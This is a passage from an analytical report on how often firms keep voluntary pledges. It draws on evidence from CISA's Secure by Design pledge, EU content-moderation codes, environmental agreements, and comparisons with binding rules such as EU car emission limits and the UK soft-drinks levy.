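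Each firm had one year from its own signing date to show progress on seven goals. An outsider could check some of them far more easily than others:

| Goal | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Whether a product offers it, but not how many customers use it |
| No default passwords | Testing the product would show this |
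| Fewer vulnerabilities of common types | Published vulnerability records give a partial picture |
| More customers installing security patches | Mostly hidden, since the firm holds the figures |
| A public policy on reporting vulnerabilities | The firm's website would show this |
| Prompt, open disclosure of vulnerabilities | Only those that someone has made public |
| Data that helps customers analyse intrusions | Testing the product would show this |

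CISA let firms that signed the pledge decide how best to meet each goal and how to show that they had met it. A firm could act on all of its products, or start with a few and publish a plan for the rest. Two firms could therefore both claim success after doing very different amounts of work.

No one appears to have published an independent count of what the signatories did. CISA planned to work with a civil-society organisation that would give an independent view of progress, according to The Record. The available evidence comes from the firms and from CISA, which recruited them. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page links to posts by firms such as Cloudflare, Fortinet and Microsoft about their own work. CISA's Jack Cable told The Record that many signatories were clearly taking the pledge seriously, and cited Microsoft's expansion of multi-factor authentication, Google's improvements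 to secure code development and Fortinet's automatic security updates.

These may well be real changes in practice, but three examples out of 248 firms are too few to establish how often firms kept the pledge, particularly since the convenor chose them. Large security companies also had commercial reasons to make such improvements without a pledge. Counting the firms that published something would show, at most, what share of them reported.

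The 68 original signatories reached their deadline in May 2025, so a researcher could now get a better count by testing their products for default passwords and looking for their disclosure policies, then doing the same for similar firms that never signed. The firms' earlier manuals and archived websites would help to show which changes came after the pledge. Until someone does this, the share of signatories that changed their practices will remain unknown.

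## Content-moderation codes convened by governments

The European Commission's codes on online speech have a much fuller record than the Secure by Design pledge, because outside groups have been testing some of the world's largest platforms since 2016. The codes began as voluntary promises, and the EU later tied them to a binding law, the Digital Services Act, so they give some idea of what firms do when breaking a promise starts to carry legal risk.

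### Testing the hate-speech code

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* with the European Commission (European Commission, 2016). The code's main commitments include clear procedures for reviewing reports from users. The companies also promised to review the majority of reports within 24 hours and remove any content that proved to be illegal hate speech, which was the promise outsiders could best measure. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, counts 12 commitments in the three-page code, which eight more firms later joined.

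The Commission tested the firms roughly once a year, in exercises lasting about six weeks. Civil society organisations looked for posts they considered illegal under national hate-speech laws and reported them as ordinary users would. If the platform ignored a report, they could try again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose expertise the platform recognises. The organisations recorded how quickly the platform responded and whether it removed the post, and the Commission published the combined results. Twelve organisations took part in 2016 and 36 in 2022.

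Each pair of figures in the table shows the percentage of reports that the platform reviewed within 24 hours, followed by the percentage of reported posts that it removed. The figures come from the Commission's factsheets and, for some of the first round, from AFP's *Internet giants must do more to combat hate speech, says EU* (2016).

| Round | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter | Instagram | TikTok |
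|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 50 / 28 | 61 / 49 | 23 / 19 | – | – |
| Spring 2017 | 58 / 67 | 43 / 66 | 39 / 37 | – | – |
| Late 2017 | 89 / 80 | 63 / 75 | 80 / 46 | – | – |
| Late 2018 | 93 / 82 | 84 / 85 | 88 / 44 | 77 / 71 | – |
| Late 2019 | 96 / 88 | 82 / 80 | 77 / 36 | 92 / 42 | – |
| Spring 2021 | 82 / 70 | 89 / 59 | 82 / 50 | 62 / 66 | 83 / 80 |
| Spring 2022 | 64 / 69 | 83 / 90 | 54 / 45 | 57 / 58 | 92 / 60 |

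Across all platforms, the share of reports reviewed within 24 hours rose from 40% in the first round to 51% in the second and 82% in the third, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online*. The share peaked at 90% in 2019, then fell to 81% in 2021 and 64% in 2022. The removal rate rose from 28% in 2016 to 72% in 2018, then slipped to 71% in 2019 and about 63% in the last two rounds.

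Judged only by the text of the code, the firms' record is very good. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* shows that Facebook was the only one of the three firms to review a majority of its reports within a day in the second round. But from late 2017 onwards, all 21 review rates in the table are above 50%, even in the 2022 round, when the average had fallen 26 points from its peak. The code's threshold was so low that platforms could become much slower without breaking their promise.

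### Why the rates rose and fell

The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2019) treats the improvement as confirmation that self-regulation works. But Reuters' *Social Media Companies are Speeding up the Removal of Online Hate Speech* (2018) pointed out that the EU had also been threatening the firms with legislation. Both accounts could be true, since the threat may be why the firms kept to the code.

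The tests cannot show how much of the improvement the code caused. They covered no similar platforms outside the code, and they began months after the firms signed, so there is no measurement from before the pledge. Platforms may have been getting faster anyway as governments and advertisers complained about hate speech.

Some of the later fall in removals came from a change in who sent the reports. According to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020), a single Lithuanian group sent 1,002 of the 4,364 reports in the 2019 round. Platforms removed about 94% of the Lithuanian posts, which raised the average. In 2021 the same group sent only 260 of 4,543 reports, and Lithuania's removal rate was about the same, according to the Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021).

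Without Lithuania, the removal rate was about 70% in 2018, 64% in 2019 and just over 60% in 2021. The fall between the 2019 and 2021 rounds is then less than half as large as the published one, and the decline starts a year earlier. Results for single platforms also vary more than a change in policy would easily explain. YouTube removed 59% of reported posts in 2021 and 90% in 2022, which suggests that some rounds contained clearer cases than others.

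The slower reviews in 2022 look more like a real change. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) shows that every platform except TikTok got worse. Facebook's rate fell by 18 points and Twitter's by 28. Elon Musk's takeover can't explain Twitter's drop, because he bought the company that October, five months after the test ended.

### What the tests cannot show

The biggest problem is that firms could tell roughly when they were being tested. The Commission gave them a general timeframe for each round, though not the exact dates, and several of the organisations told Michalon that platforms could easily spot an unusual pattern of reports. One interviewee said that at the firms' European headquarters, "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during a test. A Commission official accepted that firms were probably aware of the tests, but doubted that this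 changed how they handled hate speech.

Some of the organisations ran their own tests outside the official rounds. The sCAN project, which a French anti-racism group coordinated between 2018 and 2020, found that platforms removed a larger share of reported posts within 24 hours in official rounds than in unofficial ones, with few exceptions. Companies also mostly did worse in a "shadow" round in 2021. SafeNet, which has monitored platforms continuously since January 2023, found that most fell well short of the code during 2023 and 2024.

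These groups campaign against hate speech and have an interest in showing that platforms neglect it. SafeNet also covers a later period than the official rounds, and the official results were already getting worse by 2022. The sCAN comparison is stronger because its members processed the data from both kinds of round in the same way. The official rates are probably somewhat higher than platforms' rates in an ordinary week, although nobody has a good estimate of how much higher.

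An EU-wide average can also hide large differences between countries. In one round of another project, OpCode, platforms assessed 98% of the reported posts in Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% in Romania. With 48 to 122 posts per country, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The right target for removals is below 100%, because the organisations reported what they believed to be illegal and were sometimes wrong or at least open to challenge. Facebook disagreed with them on 12% of its cases in 2021 and 15.5% in 2022. If it was right every time and left all of those posts up, it removed about 80% of the remaining posts in 2021 and 82% in 2022. On that reading, its performance didn't fall, even though its published removal rate did. This is the most generous reading, because it relies on Facebook's own judgement of which reports were wrong.

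The tests also don't count lawful posts that platforms took down by mistake, so a platform that deleted every reported post would score 100%. Microsoft, one of the four original signatories, received no reports in the 2016, 2018, 2021 or 2022 rounds, so it has no follow-through rate for those years.

Ordinary users probably got worse results than the averages suggest. In 2022 the removal rate was 25 percentage points higher for reports sent through trusted channels than for those sent as an ordinary user, up from a gap of five points in 2018. Regulators who want to know how platforms treat the public should use the ordinary-channel figures where they exist.

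### The first results under the revised code

In January 2025 the European Commission brought a revised version of the hate-speech code under the Digital Services Act. The revised code has 12 signatories, seven of which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), independent auditors check each year whether those seven keep their commitments. Regulators also use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a service has done enough to reduce the risks it creates.

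The first test under the new rules ran from early November to mid-December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations sent 3,356 reports, and platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the content. The Commission warns that it changed the method too much to compare these figures with those for 2022, which look slightly better. The Commission concluded that the platforms had again kept their promise to review a majority of reports within a day.

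That conclusion may not hold for YouTube. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinated the exercise, published figures from about half of the participating organisations (INACH, 2026). In those figures, YouTube assessed 20% of reports within 24 hours, compared with 82% for Instagram, 77% for TikTok, 72% for Facebook and 55% for X (formerly Twitter).

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how one counts reports that got no reply. INACH measured the time until a platform replied, and YouTube did not reply to 74% of the reports. When it did reply, it usually did so within a day. In 2022, YouTube gave feedback on only 13.5% of reports, yet the Commission counted 83% as reviewed within 24 hours. YouTube may therefore have reviewed most of the 2025 reports without telling anyone. But it removed only 27% of the posts that INACH's members reported as ordinary users,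 so it is hard to be confident that anyone looked at the rest.

All of the tested services except X also objected that a significant share of the reports were disputable or mistaken. The Commission says many of the errors seem to have come from organisations using the wrong reporting channel. TikTok received 362 reports, of which only 241 counted as valid. It had removed 68% of the content reported through ordinary channels and 84% of the content reported through special ones. INACH's figures for TikTok are lower, at 62% and 67%, perhaps because INACH excluded fewer cases or because its figures cover fewer organisations. With a third of the reports excluded, anyone using these results needs the removal rate both with and without those cases.

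INACH also found that platforms did considerably better than in the previous year's exercise. The Commission published no results for that year, so the earlier figures presumably come from a different kind of test. The comparison is weak evidence that performance improved after the code gained legal weight.

### Scoring the disinformation code

The Commission's other code deals with disinformation. Compliance is harder to test because much disinformation is legal, so an outsider can't measure it by reporting false posts and counting how many the platform removes. Most assessments have instead graded the reports that platforms write about themselves.

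Platforms first signed the code in 2018. Reviewers complained that its wording was vague and that it had no measurable objectives or independent verification. In 2022, the Commission and the signatories replaced it with a much more detailed version. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) counts 44 commitments in the new version, broken down into 128 specific measures. The largest platforms must report every six months on what they have done.

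For example, one commitment is to give approved researchers access to data on disinformation. One of its measures is to help pay for an independent body that approves the researchers, and the platform has to disclose how much it contributed.

Mündges and Park led a team that examined the first full set of reports, which Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. At least two people coded each section, and the lead authors settled any disagreements. The team scored each measure 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good), depending on how fully the platform had supplied the information the code required. The average was 1.9, a little under halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores. This does not mean 63% compliance, because the scale starts at 1.

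Information was missing for 55% of the measures that called for a description and 64% of those that called for figures. Platforms did worst on helping researchers (1.6) and fact-checkers (1.7). They did best on political advertising (2.2), but three of the five had opted out of most of that section, saying they ban political advertisements. The study didn't test whether they enforce those bans.

These scores rate the platforms' reporting, not whether they changed their practices. Some of the figures platforms did supply were also hard to believe. TikTok reported that fake accounts made up 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta put the share on its platforms at around 5%.

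The signatories had promised to develop "structural indicators" to measure whether the code was reducing the spread of disinformation. They were supposed to publish a first set within nine months of signing but did not, so there was no way to tell whether the other commitments were having any effect.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, published a second assessment, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025). It covered the first half of 2024 and eight commitments on media literacy, access to data and work with fact-checkers. Two reviewers graded each service's report on whether it was complete and whether outsiders could verify it, and checked claims against other sources where possible.

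| Firm | Average score, early 2023 (1 to 3) | EDMO grades, first half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 2 high, 4 partial, 2 low |
| Meta | 2.0 | 6 partial, 2 low |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 8 low |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 2 high, 6 partial |
| Twitter | 1.0 | No longer a signatory |

Only four of the 32 grades are high, while 16 are partial and 12 are low. The success rate is 63% if partial compliance counts as success and 13% if it does not. Microsoft received eight of the 12 low grades, and Botan and Meyer suggest reading its results in light of the particular risks of its services, Bing and LinkedIn. Without Microsoft, the two rates would be 83% and 17%. The table can't show whether any firm improved after 2023, because the two studies used different scales and EDMO looked at only part of the code.

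EDMO also surveyed 91 media literacy experts, fact-checkers and researchers about how effective the platforms' efforts were. Their answers did not closely match the reporting grades. TikTok had the best grades overall, including a high one for giving researchers access to data, but the experts rated its support for research as poor and its support for fact-checking as very poor. They rated Meta's support for research as excellent, although its reports on the subject earned only partial and low grades. The survey measured perceptions rather than impact, and it took place after the period the reports covered. But the mismatch is a good reason not to use a reporting grade as a proxy for changed practice.

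### Leaving the code, or parts of it

Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, about seven months after Musk took over. Its report from a few months earlier had received the lowest possible score on every measure. Many sections were empty, and other passages seemed to be copied from the company's website. A report like that is a useful early warning that a signatory has stopped trying to meet its commitments.

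Other firms stayed in the code but dropped some of its commitments. In September 2025, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), whose members are fact-checking organisations, reported in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* that Google had withdrawn its search engine and YouTube from the chapter on cooperating with fact-checkers. LinkedIn had left the same chapter, arguing that it "is not proportionate to their risk profile". TikTok remained, but its subscription document of January 2025 made its commitment conditional on what other platforms signed up to.

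Three of the seven services that EDMO had graded therefore dropped the fact-checking chapter, and a fourth attached a condition to it. All of them still counted as signatories to the code, so a membership list would show no change. For this reason, it's better to track each commitment separately when a pledge lets firms choose among them.

The EFCSN says that some platforms were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years. This description fits YouTube, which the network says had made no effort to integrate fact-checking, better than it fits Google's search engine. The network describes Google's earlier work with fact-checkers as promising, and EDMO gave Google its only two high grades for these commitments. EDMO graded Search and YouTube together, so Search may have earned the high grades for both. Either way, Google withdrew despite its past compliance.

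Fact-checkers have a direct interest here because platforms are among their funders and partners. Their judgement of the platforms' motives is therefore less reliable than their account of who withdrew from what, which anyone can check in the subscription documents.

The timing is important because the disinformation code was about to become a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. The change took effect on 1 July 2025 and had the same consequences as for the hate-speech code. Auditors would check the commitments that each of the largest services had accepted, and regulators could use them as a benchmark for whether the service was meeting its legal duty to reduce risks. A service that ignored a commitment had previously risked little more than a bad review, but now the failure could appear in an audit and count against it in a legal case.

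The audit would not cover commitments that a service had never accepted or had withdrawn from. The easiest way for a firm to prepare for recognition was therefore to withdraw from any commitment it did not intend to carry out.

A platform that withdraws from the code still has the underlying legal duty. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, months after X left the code, partly over its measures against information manipulation. In 2024 it opened a case against Meta, which was still a signatory. The EFCSN argues that signing should not count as evidence of legal compliance when a platform has dropped or neglected so much of the code, but it still considers the code itself fit for purpose.

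### The Christchurch Call

Governments have also organized pledges on online content that had no scoring system. In May 2019, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call at a summit in Paris, two months after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch. Governments and firms including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter promised to work towards eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online.

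This resembles the Seoul commitments in form more than either of the Commission's codes does, since leaders announced it at a summit and firms from several countries accepted a short common text. But it set no numerical target or common test, so outsiders can't calculate a follow-through rate. They can only list the joint projects that followed and see who still supports it. With only that kind of information about the hate-speech code, they would have missed the slowdown of 2022, because none of the large platforms had left.

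### What the approach of binding law did

The firms seem to have complied more while legislation was only a threat. Review and removal rates under the hate-speech code rose steeply between 2016 and 2018, when the EU was warning that it might legislate.

The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the law entered into force in November 2022. The two disappointing rounds of the hate-speech tests fall between those dates. One would expect firms to make less effort in that period, because they had less to gain from good results once a law was coming and the law could not yet punish them for bad ones. This is a possible reason for the poor results, but it is speculative. The pandemic also disrupted moderation at the time, and the change in the mix of reports explains part of the fall in removals.

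When the law was in force and the two codes were about to become part of it, platforms accepted the revised hate-speech code, but several services cut back their commitments under the disinformation code. All 12 signatories of the hate-speech code agreed to take part in the new tests, including X, which had left the disinformation code.

The most likely reason for the difference is how much each code added to existing law. Hate speech is illegal in EU countries, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content whether or not they sign a code. Promising to review half of those reports within a day adds little. But no law requires a platform to work with fact-checkers. For a firm that signed the fact-checking chapter, recognition of the code turned an optional expense into one that auditors would examine every year.

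American politics offers another explanation for the withdrawals. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and early that year Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Working with fact-checkers had become politically awkward for American companies just as it was about to become auditable in Europe. It is hard to tell whether legal exposure or politics was the main cause, because fact-checking was expensive and easy to check, and it also annoyed the new administration. TikTok's condition suggests a third motive: no platform wanted to pay for something its competitors had avoided paying for.

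There is fair evidence that the prospect of legislation raised compliance in the hate-speech code's early years. The evidence that it also led firms to narrow their promises is suggestive but confounded. Both effects can occur together, and a compliance rate can then be very misleading.

Suppose a platform has accepted 40 commitments and keeps 16 of them, a rate of 40%. Before the first audit, it withdraws from 20 of the commitments it isn't keeping. Its rate rises to 80% (16 of 20), although its conduct hasn't changed. An auditor who looks only at the current commitments would correctly report that the platform keeps 80% of them. For a base rate, the denominator should stay at 40, with the 20 withdrawals counted as dropped.

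## Judging which features predict follow-through

Platforms kept their hate-speech promises better while the EU was threatening to legislate, but several narrowed their disinformation pledges once the law was in place. Anyone adjusting a base rate for a new pledge has to decide how much weight to give such a threat, as well as measurable targets with dates, outside verification, sanctions, and low cost or private benefit to the firm.

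Bryden and colleagues touch on all of these in *Voluntary agreements between government and business*, their review of 47 studies covering 36 agreements. They conclude, tentatively because of the volume and quality of the evidence, that agreements are most likely to work when they have appreciable sanctions, credible and publicised monitoring, or both. They did not grade the individual studies, and they also warn that researchers may have evaluated some agreements only because they went unusually well or badly. The individual cases in the review are therefore more useful than its overall conclusion.

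### Regulatory threat

A firm that expects a law may accept a voluntary deal to avoid it. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled this bargain between a regulator and a polluter. The firm accepts a voluntary level of effort if:

cost of the voluntary level ≤ probability of legislation × cost of the legal level

Suppose the cost of cutting pollution equals the square of the number of units cut, and a proposed law that would require a cut of 20 units has a 25% chance of passing. Complying with the law would cost 400, so the expected cost of refusing a deal is 100. The firm will therefore accept a voluntary cut of up to 10 units, because cutting 10 units also costs 100.

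A one-in-four chance of a law requiring a 20-unit cut can therefore lead a firm to agree to cut up to 10 units, because the first units are the cheapest to cut. A regulator who cares only about the expected cut should accept anything above five units, which is 25% of 20. The two sides can agree on any figure between five and 10, depending on who bargains better. Segerson and Miceli found that, with a single firm, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, and that cuts are generally larger when the law is more likely.

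The condition describes what a firm will agree to, but whether the firm keeps its pledge depends on the threat of legislation that remains after it signs. If a firm promises 10 units and the chance of legislation then falls from 25% to 4%, the most it would now accept is four units.

Governments sometimes cause this drop themselves. Bailey, in *‘Voluntary’ environmental agreements and climate policy*, describes how the German industry federation negotiated a climate pledge from 1990 but refused to sign until the government abandoned its discussions of a national carbon tax, a threat that may have led the federation to negotiate in the first place. A forecaster should therefore ask how easily a government could revive its threat if firms fell short.

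### When many firms share the threat

A threat to a whole industry is weaker than the same threat to a single firm, because each firm can hope that the others will do the work. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units. The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't do so voluntarily.

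As in the earlier example, the cost of a cut is the square of its size. Under the tax, each firm would cut two units at a cost of $4 and pay $32 in tax on the other eight, losing $36 in all. If the firms shared the cut voluntarily, each would lose only $4. But if one firm will make sure the target is met, the other can avoid any loss by making no cuts. The first firm then has to cut all four units at a cost of $16, which it still prefers to losing $36.

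In the stable outcome, one of the two firms makes the whole cut. The regulator gets everything it asked for even though only half the firms took part, but the cut costs $16 instead of the $8 it would have cost if the firms had shared it.

The tax in this example is certain to follow if the firms fail. Suppose instead that it has only a 25% chance of passing. Doing nothing then costs each firm an expected $9, so neither will spend $16 to make the cut alone. Sharing the cut is not stable, since each firm would save $4 by leaving the job to the other. Both therefore do nothing, although each would pay $4 to avoid an expected loss of $9 if it could rely on the other.

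One firm will act alone only if the tax is at least 44% likely (16 ÷ 36). If a trade association could bind both firms to an equal share, 11% would be enough (4 ÷ 36). In this example, free riding means the regulator needs a threat four times as credible to get the same result.

More ambitious targets make the problem worse. When Dawson and Segerson tighten the target from 16 units to 12, inaction by both firms becomes a stable outcome, even though the tax is certain.

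Dawson and Segerson quote a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found that small and medium-sized firms tended to free ride when a trade association signed for them. But some of these firms may not have known about their agreement. Bryden and colleagues report that local industry associations in Italy signed an environmental agreement, and only 22% of the firms it covered had heard of it.

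### The Strategic Goals Program

The best test of whether a regulatory threat predicts follow-through comes from American metal finishers, which plate and coat metal parts. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed stricter limits on wastewater from their plants. While that rule was pending, the agency and several trade associations negotiated the Strategic Goals Program, which they launched at the end of 1997.

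Members accepted seven goals for 2002, measured against 1992. The goals included cutting water use by 50%, energy use by 25%, releases of organic chemicals by 90% and releases of metals to air and water by 50%. An independent centre surveyed members every year and showed each one how it compared with the others. Members also got free environmental audits and technical help. The programme had a credible threat, dated targets, monitoring and private benefits, but no evident penalty for missing the goals.

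*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) studied 199 plants, 65 of which had joined a voluntary program before 2000. A few very large polluters dominate the non-members' average air emissions, so it is misleading to compare their 56% fall between 1995 and 2003 with the members' 7%. In 1996, the dirtiest fifth of non-members emitted an average of about 39,000 pounds, compared with under 1,400 pounds for the next fifth.

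The researchers therefore modelled which plants were likely to join, and compared percentage changes in emissions after adjusting for size, location, inspections and other differences. Joining had no statistically significant effect over the whole period. Brouhle and colleagues conclude that the programme brought little or no extra reduction, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for total air emissions runs from about 96% lower to about 53% higher, so the study could have missed a large effect.

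With the period split at 1999–2000, members did worse than non-members in the first part and better in the second. The agency proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2001, so members may have responded to the growing threat of stricter regulation. But both comparisons depend on emissions in 1999–2000, which end the first period and start the second. If members' emissions happened to be unusually high in those two years, members would appear to do worse before and better afterwards without any change in effort. The estimates are also too large to take literally, since the later one implies emissions about 95% lower than without the programme.

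The evidence for the threat itself looks stronger. In every model, plants cut their total emissions more when the share of their emissions covered by the proposed rule fell. A plant that emits 50 pounds of covered chemicals and 50 pounds of others can halve its total by eliminating either group. The covered share falls to zero if it eliminates the covered chemicals and rises to 100% if it eliminates the others. The result therefore suggests that the largest cuts came disproportionately from chemicals the rule would cover, at both members' and non-members' plants.

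That is what we would expect if firms were preparing for the rule. But the measure reflects what plants did, not how much pressure they faced beforehand, and the covered chemicals may have been easier to replace or under pressure for other reasons. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, an earlier draft by the same researchers, reports that the covered chemicals were on average four times as toxic as the plants' other reported chemicals. The whole industry also faced the rule, so there were no unthreatened metal finishers to use as a comparison.

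The rule never took effect for these firms. The agency exempted the industry in 2003 because it found that the rule would close half of the independent metal-finishing shops. A firm that had ignored both the programme and the threat of the rule would therefore have saved money.

Other evidence also links threats to follow-through. In the RSPB's count, 34% of schemes with a law, incentive or threat behind them avoided a low score, compared with 8% of the rest. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat. Forecasters can reasonably expect more follow-through when a law is likely, but the metal finishers' case shows that the threat can matter more than the pledge. Firms may prepare for a law whether or not they have signed anything, so a threat raises follow-through more than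 additionality.

### Measurable targets with dates

When a pledge includes a number and a deadline, outsiders can see whether the firm has failed, which should make failure more embarrassing and any penalty easier to apply. Without them, it may be impossible to tell. Bryden and colleagues describe a British agreement on tobacco advertising that didn't make clear what counted as a breach.

But a measurable target can still be easy to meet. German industry promised to cut its energy use by 20% between 1990 and 2005, or about 1.3% a year on average. According to OECD figures that Brouhle and colleagues cite in their draft, industry had already managed 2.3% a year between 1970 and 1993. At that rate, energy use would have fallen by about 29% in 15 years without any pledge, so firms could have kept the promise while cutting more slowly than before.

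The Strategic Goals, by contrast, were precise and ambitious, but the draft reports that total air emissions from the members studied rose between 1993 and 2003. These members were only about a quarter of the plants that had joined before 2000, and total air emissions do not correspond to any single goal. Even so, rising emissions are hard to reconcile with goals of cutting releases by 50% and 90%.

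A precise target can also shift the problem to something the target doesn't cover, even if firms keep their promise to the letter. When a South African agreement banned television advertising for tobacco, firms advertised much more on radio, which reached more people. An American ban on paying for cigarettes online covered credit cards but not personal cheques, so websites went on selling cigarettes.

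A measurable target can even make a pledge look less successful than a vaguer one. Bryden and colleagues report that a British agreement on alcohol labelling aimed for 50% of labels to comply but reached only 15%, mainly because some large producers never joined. If the agreement had promised only to "improve labelling", the same result could have been called a success. Forecasters should treat measurable targets mainly as a way to find out what happened, and expect them to have only a modest effect on what firms do.

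### Outside verification

Firms that report only on themselves can exaggerate their progress or choose what to measure. An outside check should make this harder, provided someone acts on the results.

In its early years, the American programme of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had no compulsory outside checks, and King and Lenox found that members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members. This fits the idea that verification matters, but the programme also lacked numerical targets and did not expel members for falling short, either of which could also explain the result.

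The American association later made outside certification compulsory. This change is a better test than comparing Responsible Care with other programmes, because the industry and many of the members stayed the same. The most direct studies of it are Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), on accidents, and Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), on pollution. The two outcomes are worth separating because certifiers examine how a firm manages safety and the environment, and better procedures could prevent accidents without changing what a plant releases in normal operation.

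Other schemes offer some evidence that verification helps. The stricter BBBOnLine seal program had fewer untrustworthy sites than TRUSTe's, although the numbers were small. Platforms also generally removed more reported posts in official hate-speech tests than in unofficial ones, so checking seems to improve conduct, at least while the checks last.

Monitoring is much weaker when it doesn't identify which companies fell short. The centre that surveyed metal finishers gave the agency no data that identified individual plants. This may have encouraged members to answer honestly and learn from the comparison, but a plant that made no progress had little to fear. Before raising a forecast because a pledge includes verification, forecasters should find out who chooses the checker, whether the checks cover conduct or paperwork, and who sees the results.

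### Sanctions

Penalizing each firm that breaks its promise can solve the free-rider problem with a smaller penalty than a threat to the whole industry would require. In the two-firm example, each firm's fair share of the cut costs it $4. If the agreement fined any firm $5 for not making its share, each would make it whatever it expected the other to do, and the $36 threat would no longer be necessary.

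Voluntary agreements can impose joint or individual liability. Under joint liability, every firm in the industry faces consequences if the group misses its target, even those that did their part. Under individual liability, only the firms that fell short do. Bailey notes that many agreements use both.

When the Australian government relaunched its Greenhouse Challenge in 2005, it required only the top tier of members to quantify their targets. Members faced no penalty for missing forecast reductions and could leave at any time. Critics, including a Senate committee, said the program gave firms no reason to go beyond business as usual, while the federal government considered it pivotal to the country's climate progress.

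Publicity can also work as a sanction. Bryden and colleagues suggest that naming poor performers can encourage firms to comply. But this works only if people notice, and most firms that missed their 2020 climate targets got no public attention.

Most of the counter-evidence is about what sanctions achieve, not whether firms respond to them. The threat of delisting gets most Global Compact members to report, and a tax rebate got most British firms to meet energy targets that were probably easy. A penalty makes firms do what the scheme checks, but it also gives them more reason to bargain for an easy promise beforehand. The platforms that withdrew from parts of the disinformation code before its first audit may have done so for a similar reason.

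Strong sanctions also make an agreement less voluntary. Bryden and colleagues observe that some of the most effective agreements hardly seem voluntary, because firms lost so much by staying out or falling short. The success rates of those agreements are a poor guide to a pledge that any firm can ignore without penalty.

### Low cost and private benefit

A firm is more likely to keep a promise that costs little or pays for itself. This is almost true by definition, but it explains many of the differences in which promises firms keep within a single scheme. Global Compact members added cheap policies without improving on costlier measures, and far more Safe Harbor members had a privacy policy than met the scheme's rules on disputes.

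The evidence from metal finishers is weaker. Emissions fell by a larger percentage over the following years at plants that had higher emissions in 1996, whether or not they had joined. Brouhle and colleagues think that these plants still had cheap improvements available. That is plausible, but some plants probably had unusually high emissions in 1996 and would have had lower emissions later without doing anything.

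Private benefits work best when a firm has to earn them. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which a firm could in effect delay inspections and possible fines by getting certified as clean. A certificate that is hard to get gives a polluter a good reason to clean up, but one that is easy to get mainly attracts firms that expect to be fined. The 33/50 programme avoided that risk. Innes and Sam quote the agency's assurance that firms that joined would still face normal enforcement and firms that stayed out would face no special scrutiny.

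The Strategic Goals Program gave members free help whether or not they reached the goals. Such help lowers the cost of keeping a promise, but a firm can accept a free audit and ignore the advice.

Low cost is therefore a good predictor of follow-through and a poor one of additionality, since firms often take money-saving steps without signing anything.

### The same problem under a promise and a law

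Two European cases allow a rough comparison between a voluntary target and a binding measure.

In 1998, the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 grams by 2008. The target was measurable and had a deadline, governments collected the figures, and the European Commission had said it would consider legislation if the industry failed. By 2008 the average was about 154 grams, so carmakers had delivered roughly 70% of the promised cut.

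The EU then passed a regulation in 2009 that set an average for new cars of 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. If its average was over the target, it faced a fine for each excess gram, multiplied by the number of cars it sold. The official average across all manufacturers fell by about 2.5 grams a year from 1995 to 2008, then by nearly five grams a year from 2008 to 2015, when it reached about 120 grams.

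The law's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. Carmakers got better at scoring well on the official laboratory test, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road grew from around 10% in the early 2000s to around 40% by 2015. At that point, a car officially rated at 120 grams emitted nearly 170 on the road. Fuel prices, car taxes and the recession also affected which cars people bought. Making each firm liable still seems to have increased effort, though some of that effort went into passing the test.

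In 2016, the British government asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the products that contributed most to children's intake, such as biscuits, cereals and yoghurts. The average sugar content of these products fell by only about 3.5% between 2015 and 2020. This arrangement was weaker than most pledges, because the government set the target and companies did not have to sign up to it.

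The government announced a levy on soft drinks in 2016 and introduced it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24p on those with at least 8 grams. Between 2015 and 2020, the average sugar content of drinks covered by the levy fell by about 46%. Many companies changed their recipes before the levy took effect, so a law that was certain to come had much the effect we would expect from a strong threat.

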